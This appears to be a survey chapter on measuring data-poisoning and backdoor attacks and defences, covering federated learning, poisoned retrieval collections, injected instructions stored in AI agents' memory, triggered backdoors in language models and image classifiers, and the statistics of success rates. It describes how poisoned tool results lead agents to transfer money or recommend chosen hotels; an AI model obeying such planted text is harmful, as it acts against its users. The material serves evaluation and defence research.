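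Ordinary performance can also change from round to round. *Technical Report* (2022), a study of backdoors planted at rounds 10, 15 and 20, found that main-task accuracy usually dropped suddenly after these early attacks, then gradually recovered. Attacks on a model that had nearly finished learning barely changed main-task accuracy. If a study takes backdoor accuracy from the round of the attack and main-task accuracy from the end of training, it may report a pair of results that no single model had. Both should be measured at the same rounds and compared with a run without the attack at each of those rounds.

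### How many clients could an attacker control?

*Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), a critical evaluation of poisoning attacks on federated systems in commercial use, argues that experiments often assume unrealistic shares of malicious clients. One percent is a single client in a simulation of 100, but it would be a million phones in a system with 100 million users, a size that Bagdasaryan and colleagues discuss. In their image experiment, data poisoning needed 20% of clients, which would be 20 million phones at that scale, and even 0.01% would be 10,000.

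A simulation with few clients can't test an attacker who controls only a small share of them. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 attacks and 17 defences on two image datasets, with two federated algorithms and two ways of dividing the data among clients, for 2,040 combinations. Its illustration of how the data are divided uses 20 clients, and one attacker among 20 is 5% of the total. Testing a share of 0.01% takes at least 10,000 clients.

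All clients in their experiments, including the attackers, also take part in every round. In the Reddit setting, about 99% of rounds would include none of the eight attackers, which leaves honest clients time to undo the damage. An attack that works with 5% malicious clients in every round could therefore fail at the same share if the attackers take part only occasionally. Researchers may test large shares because most of the 17 defences assume only that malicious clients are in the minority, and testing that assumption requires a share close to half.

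Zhang, Liu and colleagues measure ordinary performance by accuracy and the targeted outcome by ASR. Eight of their attacks send malicious updates mainly to ruin the model, so a fall in accuracy means those attacks succeeded. The ranking of these attacks depended on the dataset. On MNIST, the three strongest all shape malicious updates to look like honest ones or exploit gaps in how defences compare updates. On CIFAR-10, the top three were entirely different and included two of the crudest, which send random noise or reverse the direction of an update.

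These attacks also limit the size of an update differently. The enlarged updates in the backdoor experiments were 100 times their original size. An attack called MinMax instead keeps the malicious update no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. When clients have very different data, their honest updates are farther apart, so the attacker can send a larger change. To make results comparable, a study could report the size of each malicious update divided by the median size of the honest ones in the same round.

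### Documents that a model looks up

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a user asks a question, the system searches a collection of texts for the most relevant ones and gives them to a language model with the question. An attacker who can add texts to the collection doesn't need to change the model, but a poisoned text can affect the answer only if the system retrieves it.

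In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) compared 13 such attacks. Some were meant to produce a false answer to a chosen question, such as naming Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI. Others were meant to make the system refuse to answer chosen questions, or refuse whenever a trigger phrase appeared. For attacks on chosen questions, the budget is the number of poisoned texts per question, so an attacker who writes five texts for each of 100 questions has to place 500 in total.

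A poison rate for the whole collection would be misleading. The system in the benchmark passes on only the five texts most similar to the question, so a poisoned text competes for those five places. A million extra articles about gardening wouldn't weaken an attack on a question about OpenAI, but a few more accurate texts about OpenAI might. The researchers tested this by adding medium and large numbers of texts with correct answers to five standard question sets. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, the results for three of the attacks were:

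| Attack | ASR, original collection | ASR, medium expansion | ASR, large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Black-box prompt injection | 94% | 16% | 8% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 50% | 20% |

In the original collection, retrieval returned only one correct text for most questions, which left room for poisoned texts in the other four places. The expansions filled more of those places with correct texts.

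A poisoned text must also influence the model once it is retrieved. Zhang, Xin and colleagues measured retrieval separately with an F1 score, which is higher when the system retrieves more of the poison. In the medium expansion, PoisonedRAG had a retrieval score of 0.48 and CorruptRAG-AK had 0.40, but CorruptRAG-AK succeeded more than four times as often, so measuring only retrieval would have put the two attacks in the wrong order. CorruptRAG-AK's individual texts evidently had more influence on the model once they were among the five retrieved.

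The retrieval score also helps explain why an attack failed. Phantom, a trigger-phrase attack, had an ASR of zero on Natural Questions, and its retrieval score was also zero, so the model never received the poisoned text. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, another trigger attack had a perfect retrieval score but still an ASR of zero. The same attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on the other four original sets. Perhaps yes-or-no questions are harder to block, but the contrast is sharp enough to justify checking the table for a mistake.

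### Accuracy on the attacked questions is not ordinary performance

The benchmark reports accuracy next to ASR, but both come from the same 100 targeted questions. For PoisonedRAG on the original collection, 27% of answers were correct, 62% were the attacker's and 11% were neither. The accuracy figure shows what happened when the attack failed, but not whether the system still answers untargeted questions correctly.

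Measuring ordinary performance requires a separate set of questions that the attacker didn't choose, including some closely related to the targeted ones. A poisoned text that names Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI might also be among the top five results for a question about who founded the company, and a wrong answer to that question would count against ordinary performance. As a control, the evaluator can easily remove the poisoned texts and ask the same model the same questions again.

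The researchers measured ASR only on questions to which the system didn't give the attacker's answer before the attack. The control rate on these questions is therefore zero, or close to zero if answers vary between runs.

Changing the system's design can change how often it retrieves poisoned documents. Attacks were less effective in multi-turn conversations, where the system rewrites the user's question before searching, so poison written to match the original wording may no longer match. They were also less effective against systems that search only when they need to. A low ASR in such a system may mean that it rarely retrieved the poison, and the model could still be just as easily misled by any poison it does retrieve.

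### Following poison through an agent's memory

An AI agent with memory saves information from one session and looks it up in later ones, so a poisoned text can affect tasks long after the agent first reads it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 155 sequences of 3 to 60 tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Each task was a new session, so only the memory carried information over from earlier ones. The attacker added one text to one tool result, usually during the first task, and did nothing afterwards. The text contained an instruction to do something the user didn't want, such as transfer $10 to a particular account or recommend a particular hotel.

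The researchers measured several steps separately:

- The insertion rate is the share of runs in which the poison is in memory after the session in which the agent first read it.
- The retrieval rate is the share of later tasks for which the memory system supplies the poison to the agent.
- Behavioural reach is the share of runs in which the agent does what the attacker wants on at least one later task.
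- Task-level reach is the share of all later tasks on which the agent does so.
- Task utility is the share of all the user's tasks that the agent completes correctly.

Written out, the two measures of reach are

behavioural reach = runs with at least one success after the insertion session ÷ all runs

task-level reach = later tasks with a success ÷ all later tasks

Both exclude the session in which the agent first read the attacker's text, because the agent could obey the text in that session without using memory. The insertion and retrieval rates rely on a language model judge, which counts paraphrases and fragments of the attacker's text as well as exact copies.

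In the main experiment, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna did 93 sequences of tasks, each within one domain. The researchers tested five memory systems and had another model revise the attacker's text to work better against each one. The results with the revised texts were:

| Memory system | Inserted | Retrieved | Success when retrieved | Task-level reach | Behavioural reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
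| A-MEM | 97.9% | 93.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 30.6% | 30.4% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 64.1% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 29.3% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 32.1% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

Graphiti's memory contained the poison in every run, but its search returned it for fewer than a third of later tasks. Graphiti stores whole sessions, but its search returns short facts about how things are related. In one run the researchers inspected, those facts left out the attacker's instruction. Someone who checked only whether the poison was stored would have overestimated the danger.

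For every system in the table, the retrieval rate multiplied by the success rate when retrieved equals the task-level reach, apart from rounding. The agents therefore almost never did what the attacker wanted on tasks where memory hadn't supplied the poison. The two rates also show which step an improved attack affects. Against Letta, the revised text raised task-level reach from 15.3% to 46.3%. Retrieval rose only from 64.9% to 72.2%, while success when retrieved rose from 23.6% to 64.1%, so most of the gain came from more persuasive text.

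Testing only the agent's immediate reaction would have missed many of the runs in which it followed the revised text. With Graphiti, the agent followed the text immediately in 4.3% of runs but on some later task in 30.1%. With A-MEM, the figures were 19.4% and 71.0%.

### One text, many tasks

Behavioural reach resembles the any-of-32 rate for backdoored agents, except that the number of chances varies from run to run. After the first session, the poison has two chances to succeed in a run with three tasks and 34 in a run with 35. Behavioural reach therefore tends to be higher in longer runs, while task-level reach gives long runs more weight because they contain more tasks. The two measures can rank systems differently. Letta had the highest task-level reach, but A-MEM and Memora had more runs with at least one success, so Letta's successes were concentrated in fewer runs.

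The poison can also multiply after the attacker stops writing. An agent that follows a malicious instruction may save a record of what it did, and that record can pass the instruction on. With A-MEM and the revised text, 63% of the sessions that retrieved poison included at least one poisoned entry added after the original insertion, compared with 40% for the simpler text. Counting poisoned entries at the end of a run would therefore overstate the attacker's budget, which was one text in every case.

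The same poisoned text can have very different effects on different models. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues reused the texts written for GPT-5.6-Luna on three other models. With GPT-5.4-mini, Graphiti retrieved the poison for 38.1% of later tasks, but the agent followed it on only 0.3%. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta supplied it every time and task-level reach was 15.1%, about a third of the figure for Luna. The researchers didn't adapt the texts to these models, which may explain part of the difference. They also changed the model that writes the memories along with the agent's model, so the results don't isolate the effect of either change.

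The poison's reach also depends on when it is inserted. When it arrived halfway through the sequence, Letta's task-level reach fell from 46.3% to 6.7%, while Mem0's rose slightly, from 21.0% to 25.0%. Describing the budget as "one poisoned text" is therefore incomplete unless the study also states what the memory already contained.

In 31 longer sequences, the agent switched between the four domains. Each sequence was run with each of the four attack goals, for 124 runs per memory system. Letta's agent carried out the attacker's request on 38.1% of later tasks in the targeted domain and on 6.4% of tasks in the others. The 6.4% is spillover if the attacker wanted to affect only the targeted domain. Retrieval was almost as common outside that domain (55.0%) as inside it (57.8%), so the difference arose mainly because the agent was less likely to follow an instruction that had little to do with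 its current task.

When the researchers repeated these runs after filling the memory with about 48 ordinary conversations, task-level reach fell for every system. For Letta it dropped from 14.3% to zero, although the poison had entered its memory in 96% of runs. With no successes in 124 runs, the true behavioural reach could still be as high as about 2.4%, or somewhat higher because the runs reuse the same 31 sequences. Memora had the highest task-level reach, at 5.3%. A run contained about 21 later tasks on average, and in 45.2% of Memora's runs the agent did what the attacker wanted at least once.

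### Did the agents still do their work?

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that poisoning largely preserves task utility. They base this on a comparison between poisoned runs with a full memory and runs without poison. In the poisoned runs, the agents followed the poison on at most 5.3% of later tasks, so it had little opportunity to interfere with the user's work. The poison did more harm when each agent was asked a question about the earlier conversations at the end of the run. Accuracy fell for A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0, while the changes for Letta and Memora were not significant. An evaluator who checked only whether the agent finished its tasks would have missed this loss.

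The poison had much more effect in the runs within one domain, which compare the simple text with the revised text. With the revised text, task utility was 15.8 points lower for Letta and 11.5 points lower for A-MEM, which would be serious losses if the poison caused them. But task utility was 8.4 points higher for Memora, although the agent followed the revised text more often than the simple text in all three systems. A more effective poison is unlikely to improve an agent's task performance, so other differences between runs can probably shift task utility by several points. Separating those differences from the poison's effect would take repeated runs of the same tasks with a clean memory.

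## Why does the same attack score differently in different studies?

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on the model, the training procedure, the data and the targets as well as on the attack. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, measured how much these conditions matter for image classifiers. They reproduced four published attacks close to their original setups, then changed parts of each setup in turn. None of the four attacks involves wrong labels:

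- Feature Collision is the attack from the dog-and-fish experiment. It alters training images so that the network represents them almost as it represents the target image.
- Convex Polytope surrounds the target's representation with those of several altered images.
- Clean Label Backdoor distorts training images and adds a small patch, which later serves as the trigger.
- Hidden Trigger Backdoor makes the network represent altered images like images with a patch, although the patch never appears in the training data.

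Each trial used one of ten trained copies of the network, a target image and a set of images to alter, all chosen at random. Over 100 trials, the four attacks succeeded 92%, 88%, 86% and 69% of the time. Their ranking means little because the setups differed so much. For example, Convex Polytope's attacker altered five of 500 training images, and Hidden Trigger Backdoor's altered 800 of 50,000.

### What happened when the setup changed?

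| Setup | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope | Clean Label Backdoor | Hidden Trigger Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Data augmentation and standard training | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Network the attacker hasn't seen | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |
| Pixels change by at most 8 levels of 255 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
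| Victim pretrained on other images | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Target image flipped | 7% | 40% | not tested | not tested |

Two of these figures match the first row because the condition didn't change. Convex Polytope's original victim was already a ResNet-18, and Clean Label Backdoor's original test already used a network the attacker hadn't seen.

Data augmentation means randomly flipping and cropping the training images, which most developers do anyway. It reduced Feature Collision's success rate from 92% to 51%. For Convex Polytope, the main text reports a drop from 88% to 19.09%, but the appendix gives 12%. A rate of 19.09% can't come from 100 trials, but it could come from 21 successes in 110.

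That row also changes the scaling of pixel values and, for these two attacks, the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight updates). With the other changes but the original optimiser, Adam, the rates were 42% and 37%. Switching to the more common SGD lowered Convex Polytope's rate by 25 points and raised Feature Collision's by nine, though that rise could be chance. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that models trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison, but these figures support that only for Convex Polytope.

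An attacker who expects augmentation can design the poison to withstand it. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) tested a newer attack that succeeded every time against a ResNet-18 trained without augmentation and 32.5% of the time against one trained with it. When the attacker simulated random flips and crops while designing the poison, success against the augmented victim rose to 91.3%. The drops in the table therefore apply to attacks as first published, and improved versions might recover much of the loss.

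Feature Collision scored 4% against a ResNet-18 the attacker hadn't seen, and also 4% in the row above, where the attacker apparently designed the poison on that network. Its low score therefore seems to come from the network itself, rather than from the attacker not knowing the victim's design. For Hidden Trigger Backdoor, changing the network lowered success from 69% to 18%, and hiding it from the attacker lowered success further, to 2%.

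Flipping the target image is a rough substitute for photographing the same object again. Attackers can prepare for new photographs too. In *Bullseye Polytope*, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) designed poison from several photographs of one object, and the attack succeeded on 49.56% of photographs they hadn't used. That was over 16 percentage points higher than when they designed the poison from a single photograph, without using more poisoned images.

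The limit on pixel changes matters because the original papers describe their poisoned images as natural-looking. Schwarzschild and colleagues show an image of a cat that Feature Collision had made unrecognisable. Under a limit of 8 levels, which keeps changes hard to see, that attack almost stopped working. Hidden Trigger Backdoor's fall from 69% to 59% is harder to interpret because the main text gives its original limit as 16 levels, but the appendix gives it as 8. If the appendix is right, the limit didn't change and the ten-point drop is due to chance.

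Even the pattern on a backdoor's patch can greatly affect how often the attack succeeds. Clean Label Backdoor succeeded 86% of the time with its own three-by-three-pixel patch, but only 2% of the time with the other backdoor's patch shrunk to the same size.

### The same 1% of a larger dataset

Schwarzschild and colleagues also enlarged the training set from 500 to 50,000 images while poisoning 1% of it throughout. These are some of the sizes they tested:

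| Training images | Poisoned images | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope | Clean Label Backdoor | Hidden Trigger Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 63% | 88% | 10% | 50% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 76% | 76% | 4% | 56% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

At a 1% poison rate, Convex Polytope is the best of the four attacks when the training set has 500 images and the worst when it has 50,000, so a comparison that states only the rate could favour almost any of them. Souly and colleagues later found that the number of poisoned examples predicts success better than the rate in language models, but stating that number wouldn't make these results comparable either, because Convex Polytope became less effective as its number of poisoned images rose a hundredfold.

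As described in the paper, the two experiments share one setup, with five poisoned images among 500. In that setup, Convex Polytope succeeded in 88 of 100 trials in the original-setup test and in all 50 trials here. A gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred comparisons, so the two tests probably differed in some way that the paper doesn't describe.

### A benchmark with fixed rules

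To make attacks comparable, Schwarzschild and colleagues built a benchmark that tests every attack on the same randomly chosen sets of targets and starting images, usually 100 sets. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 levels and gets one trained network to practise on. Backdoor patches are five pixels by five.

In the transfer tests, the victim takes a pretrained network and trains only a new last layer, on data the network hasn't seen. The CIFAR-10 version uses 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. The researchers test the poison on the network the attacker received and on two others. In the from-scratch tests, the victim trains a whole network on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned. A second set of tests uses TinyImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes, with 250 poisoned images.

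They added Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew to the original four attacks. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 transfer, known network | CIFAR-10 transfer, unseen | CIFAR-10 from scratch | TinyImageNet transfer, known network | TinyImageNet transfer, unseen | TinyImageNet from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex Polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
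| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26 | not tested | not tested | 32 |
| Clean Label Backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

Rankings still change between settings. Convex Polytope beats Feature Collision on a known CIFAR-10 network but loses to it by 35 points on TinyImageNet. Bullseye Polytope is far ahead in both tests on a known network, yet it almost never works when the victim trains from scratch on CIFAR-10. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that it leads Witches' Brew by 12 points when the victim trains from scratch on TinyImageNet. But that test has only 25 trials, so the lead is 11 successes against eight and could easily be chance.

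The number of poisoned images a benchmark allows also affects how the attacks rank. When the researchers raised it from 25 to 250 in the CIFAR-10 transfer test and kept the dataset at 2,500 images, Feature Collision rose from 22% to 93% and Convex Polytope only from 33% to 49%. That dataset size also favors the attacks, since in a test of seven sizes with 1% poison, all four original attacks scored within a percentage point of their best at 2,500 images.

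An attack can also have several scores on the same benchmark. Witches' Brew averages 26% in the table, but Geiping and colleagues reported 30% for a basic version and 41% for one that designs the poison using several kinds of network. Most of the 11-point gain came from one victim network, VGG11, where success rose from 8% to 35%.

Some of the published scores conflict. Feature Collision is listed at 22% against a known CIFAR-10 network, but the paper's appendix gives 16%. It is listed at 2% against unseen TinyImageNet networks, but the benchmark's web page, by Schwarzschild and colleagues, gives 32%, which would make it the best attack in that column. Anyone who submits a new attack to the page must publish the poisoned datasets, so others can repeat the test without redesigning the poison.

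### Does the benchmark report ordinary accuracy?

Schwarzschild and colleagues' appendix lists the accuracy of their networks before poisoning, but they don't report it after poisoning, so a reader can't calculate the collateral damage. The damage is probably small for an attack with a handful of altered images, as it was in the dog-and-fish experiment, but that is harder to assume for an attack with 500 or 800.

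Feature Collision succeeded 92% of the time against a network that classified only 74.0% of ordinary test images correctly. With data augmentation and SGD, the same kind of network reached 85.9% accuracy, and the attack's success rate fell to 51%. Few developers would knowingly choose the less accurate network, so the original setup tested the attack on a network unlikely to be used in practice.

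Papers on backdoor defences still often omit clean accuracy. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 of them. Among those at AI conferences, about 65% reported attack success rate (ASR), but only 48% reported clean accuracy. At security conferences, the figures were about 80% and 39%.

### How precise is a success rate?

When each trial is independent and either succeeds or fails, the standard error of the success rate is

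standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *N*)

where *p* is the success rate and *N* is the number of trials. At 86% with 100 trials it is 3.5 points, and at 50% with 10 trials it is 15.8 points. The 95% margin is about twice as wide, so the second result is compatible with true rates from roughly 20% to 80%. Even with 100 trials each, an attack that scores 90% is only just distinguishable from one that scores 80%.

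Studies often run few trials because each one requires training a model. According to Schwarzschild and colleagues, the original papers used 30 trials per experiment for Feature Collision and 50 for Convex Polytope. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) averaged its results over 10 random pairs of classes, and *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) still used 10 random pairs of target and poison.

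The standard error formula fails when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. Ten successes in ten trials give a standard error of zero, as if the attack could never fail. Schwarzschild and colleagues avoid this by setting *p* to one half whenever there are fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures. That overstates the uncertainty. For example, they report a 4% success rate with a standard error of 5 points, a range that includes negative success rates.

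Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, studied the same problem in tests of language models. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals from the usual formula that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

(*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*N* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *N* + *z*² ÷ 4*N*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *N*)

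with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For four successes in 100 trials it runs from 1.6% to 9.8%, and for ten in ten from 72% to 100%.

### Eighty models, ten targets

Trials that share a target aren't independent. Geiping and colleagues chose 10 targets and trained eight victim models for each, 80 in all. If those were 80 independent trials, the 32.5% success rate against augmentation would have a standard error of 5.2 points. They report a standard error of 12.3 points, about what 15 independent trials would give. It is larger because the attack succeeded on most of the models for some targets and on few or none for others.

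With *T* targets and *m* models per target, the standard error is approximately

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) ÷ *m*) ÷ *T*)

where *ρ* measures how similar the results for one target are, from 0 (no more alike than results for different targets) to 1 (identical). Their figures imply a *ρ* of about 0.64. Training any number of extra models for the same 10 targets would then reduce the standard error only from 12.3 to about 11.9 points, while training one model for each of 80 targets would reduce it to 5.2. More targets are therefore the better use of a fixed computing budget, unless the aim is to learn about particular targets.

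The choice of classes also affects the score, though Schwarzschild and colleagues' evidence is weaker than their claim that success rates "change dramatically" with the pair of classes. They compared random pairs with the specific pairs used in two original papers. Feature Collision's success rate was 12 points lower on its original pair than on random pairs, which is probably a real difference. Convex Polytope's was five points lower, which could be chance. Neither original pair was unusually easy to attack.

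Random variation in training can be just as large for language models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to detect malicious prompts, with a trigger that makes it call them harmless. With 22 poisoned examples, the mean ASR over three seeds was 68.9%, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points, while clean accuracy stayed steady. The seed determined which examples were poisoned, the starting weights and the order of the data, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the variation. The mean was higher with 21 poisoned examples, at 78.9%, but this isn't good evidence that the extra example weakened the attack. With 23 examples, the attack nearly always worked and the standard deviation was only 2.4 points.

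### Which targets are hard to poison?

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, which objects to averaging over random targets, proposes ways to predict a target's difficulty from clean models alone. Its main measure is ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA). The researchers train several models on clean data and, throughout training, record how each one classifies the target:

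EPA = correct predictions of the target ÷ all recorded predictions of the target

An image that every model classifies correctly from early in training onward has an EPA close to 1. If the true label is unknown, the dominant prediction score uses the most common prediction in its place.

To test the measure, they took the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each of CIFAR-10's ten classes. They attacked each image with the method from *Witches' Brew*, once for every wrong label, and trained eight models each time, for 72,000 poisoned models in all. For planes, the attack succeeded 47.3% of the time on high-EPA images and 93.8% on low-EPA ones. The results for three pictures of cars were:

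| EPA | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.9988 | 22.2% |
| 0.6775 | 90.3% |
| 0.0275 | 98.6% |

Clean models almost always misclassified the third car during training, so some of its 98.6% score may not be due to poison. But a clean model gives only one answer, which can match at most one of the nine wrong labels, so accidental matches could account for at most 11 points of that score.

Poisoning more of the data didn't remove the difference between easy and hard images. In a test with ten images of each kind, attacks on the easy images succeeded 70.0% of the time with 0.1% of the data poisoned. Attacks on the hard images needed 1.5% to reach the same rate, and at 5% they succeeded only 72.5% of the time.

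Difficulty also depends on which wrong answer the attacker wants. For pictures of birds, average success was 60% for the hardest wrong label and 84% for the easiest. EPA can't predict this because it doesn't take the attacker's label into account, so the researchers propose two further measures. The poisoning distance *δ* is how far one must move the clean model's weights to get the wrong answer:

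*δ* = smallest *m* for which a model with weights *w* − *m* × *g* gives the attacker's label

Here *w* is the clean model's weights and *g* is the gradient of its error when the attacker's label counts as correct. The other measure, *τ*, is a lower bound on the share of poisoned data an attacker would need. For eight of the ten classes, each measure gave the correct order for the hardest and easiest wrong labels. Both measures are also quick to compute. Calculating *δ* for all nine wrong labels took 1.3 seconds, while training a model from scratch for an actual attack took up to an hour and 40 minutes.

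EPA separates extreme cases better than ordinary ones. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with success was only −0.14 for the *Witches' Brew* method, so it explained about 2% of the variation. For Bullseye Polytope the correlation was −0.51. On TinyImageNet the pattern did not hold, and in one test the low-EPA images were harder to poison than the high-EPA ones (25% against 66%). The researchers suspect that 500 training images per class were too few for the models to learn stable predictions. EPA may therefore be useful for choosing test cases on CIFAR-10, but an evaluator should check it on each new dataset before relying on it.

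### Average, hardest or easiest?

Suppose attack A succeeds half the time on every target, while attack B always succeeds on half of the targets and never on the rest. Both average 50% across all targets. A also scores 50% on both the hardest and easiest tenths of targets, but B scores zero on the hardest tenth and 100% on the easiest.

Which attack is more dangerous depends on how the attacker gets a target. Geiping and colleagues describe an attacker who wants a luggage scanner to classify one particular bag as safe. If the attacker can't tell how hard that bag is to misclassify, the average is the best estimate of success, and the two attacks are equally good. An attacker who can choose among many bags and tell which are easy would do better with B.

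*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* recommends that evaluators report success on the hardest targets, which it calls the worst case, meaning the worst for the attacker. This is a demanding test of a new method, because an attack that scores high on these targets works on almost any target. But an attack that scores low on them can still be a serious threat to a defender, since one attack succeeded on 47% of attempts against hard planes and 94% against easy ones.

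For a defender, the easiest targets are the worst case, and the paper recommends protecting those first. A clean model already misclassifies some of them, so they need no poison. The easy targets that a clean model classifies correctly are more useful. In its transfer-learning tests, the paper included only images that every clean model got right at the end of training. Bullseye Polytope still succeeded on 94.7% of attempts against the low-EPA images and 49.8% against the high-EPA ones. Feature Collision succeeded on 28.4% and 1.2%, respectively.

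## How should a defence be judged on both outcomes?

A defence against poisoning can filter the training data, change how the model trains or repair the finished model. It is meant to lower the attack success rate (ASR), but ruining the model can do that too. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) tested six existing defences on a version of CIFAR-10 that contained seven backdoors. The defence with the lowest average ASR, a filter that looks for unusual frequency patterns in images, cut it from 81.1% to 28.5%. But the filter discarded so much data that the model classified only 9.84% of clean images correctly, about as many as it would by guessing among the ten classes.

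Most defences have a setting that controls their strength, such as the share of the data that a filter removes. Stronger settings often lower both ASR and ordinary accuracy, so an evaluator needs both numbers at every setting tested.

### Plotting accuracy against ASR

The usual plot has ASR on the horizontal axis and ordinary accuracy on the vertical axis, with one point for each setting and one for the undefended model. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses these axes to compare backdoor defences. Good defences appear in the top left corner, where accuracy is high and ASR is low.

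In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) tested three defences at several strengths. Private training adds noise to the model's updates so that no single example has much influence. Adversarial training uses images altered to cause mistakes, which makes the model less sensitive to small changes. In their own method, adversarial poisoning, the defender creates poison during training and teaches the model to classify images correctly anyway. They used the Bullseye Polytope attack, poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and ran 20 trials per setting. They also tested spectral signatures, a filter that removes images with unusual internal representations.

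| Defence | Setting | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 91.97% |
| Private training | Noise 0.0001 | 100% | 92.72% |
| Private training | Noise 0.001 | 100% | 91.26% |
| Private training | Noise 0.01 | 85% | 69.78% |
| Adversarial training | Pixel changes up to 8 levels | 5% | 77.80% |
| Adversarial training | Pixel changes up to 16 levels | 5% | 58.98% |
| Adversarial poisoning | 25% of each batch | 90% | 91.24% |
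| Adversarial poisoning | 50% of each batch | 70% | 89.83% |
| Adversarial poisoning | 75% of each batch | 10% | 88.64% |
| Spectral signatures | Told the number of poisons | 0% | 92.09% |

Adversarial training at 8 levels is better than the strongest private training on both measures, with a lower ASR and higher accuracy. It isn't better on both than the strongest adversarial poisoning, which has twice the ASR but almost 11 points more accuracy. The attack succeeded in two of 20 trials against adversarial poisoning and one of 20 against adversarial training, so the difference in ASR could easily be chance.

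To compare whole defences, an evaluator can set a minimum accuracy and find the lowest ASR that each defence achieves above it. With a minimum of 90%, adversarial poisoning only lowers ASR to 90%, and adversarial training has no setting that meets it. With a minimum of 85%, adversarial poisoning lowers ASR to 10%. A defence is better for every user only if it has the lower ASR at every minimum. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) used such a limit, allowing defences to reduce clean accuracy by at most 2%, and found that the remaining ASR fell roughly linearly as the allowed loss grew.

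Spectral signatures has the best results in the table, but Geiping and colleagues told the filter exactly how many images were poisoned, which a real defender wouldn't know. It also did badly against a different attack, a backdoor planted with a small noisy patch in 5% of the training images. There the filter lowered accuracy from 91.8% to 77.3% and ASR only from 69.9% to 68.6%. On the same backdoor, a version of adversarial poisoning that pastes pieces of other images into the training images lowered ASR to 25.8% and accuracy by only 0.4 points. Each attack therefore needs its own plot. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) likewise finds that how well language-model defences perform depends on the type of attack.

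More poison can make a defence look better. Wu and colleagues found that, for defences that fine-tune the model on clean data, the attack success rate after the defence first rose with the poison rate and then fell sharply. They suggest that a heavily poisoned model fits clean data less well, so fine-tuning changes it more. Testing only at the highest poison rate could therefore miss the attacks that these defences handle worst.

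The defender also has to choose a setting without knowing the trigger. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) point out in *TARE* that the usual BackdoorBench results for ANP, a defence that removes suspicious neurons, use a threshold chosen using the attack success rate (ASR) on the test set. With a rule that didn't use ASR, ANP lowered a clean model's accuracy by 6.4 points instead of 2.5.

### What does the defence cost a clean model?

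A developer who applies a defence as a precaution may have no poisoned data. The accuracy a poisoned model loses under a defence doesn't show how much a clean model would lose, so evaluating the defence also requires applying it to a clean model as a control.

Xu and colleagues ran eight defences on models with a BadNets backdoor and on control models trained in the same way with at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant a backdoor. Seven defences cost the control models between 0.13 and 5.70 points of accuracy. The eighth cost them 33 points. One defence, SAU, lowered the backdoored models' accuracy by 1.39 points but the control models' by 2.70. If *p* is the chance that a model has a backdoor, the expected cost is

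expected cost = (1 − *p*) × cost on a clean model + *p* × cost on a backdoored model

With a 1% chance of a backdoor, SAU's expected cost is 2.69 points, almost twice the figure from the backdoored models.

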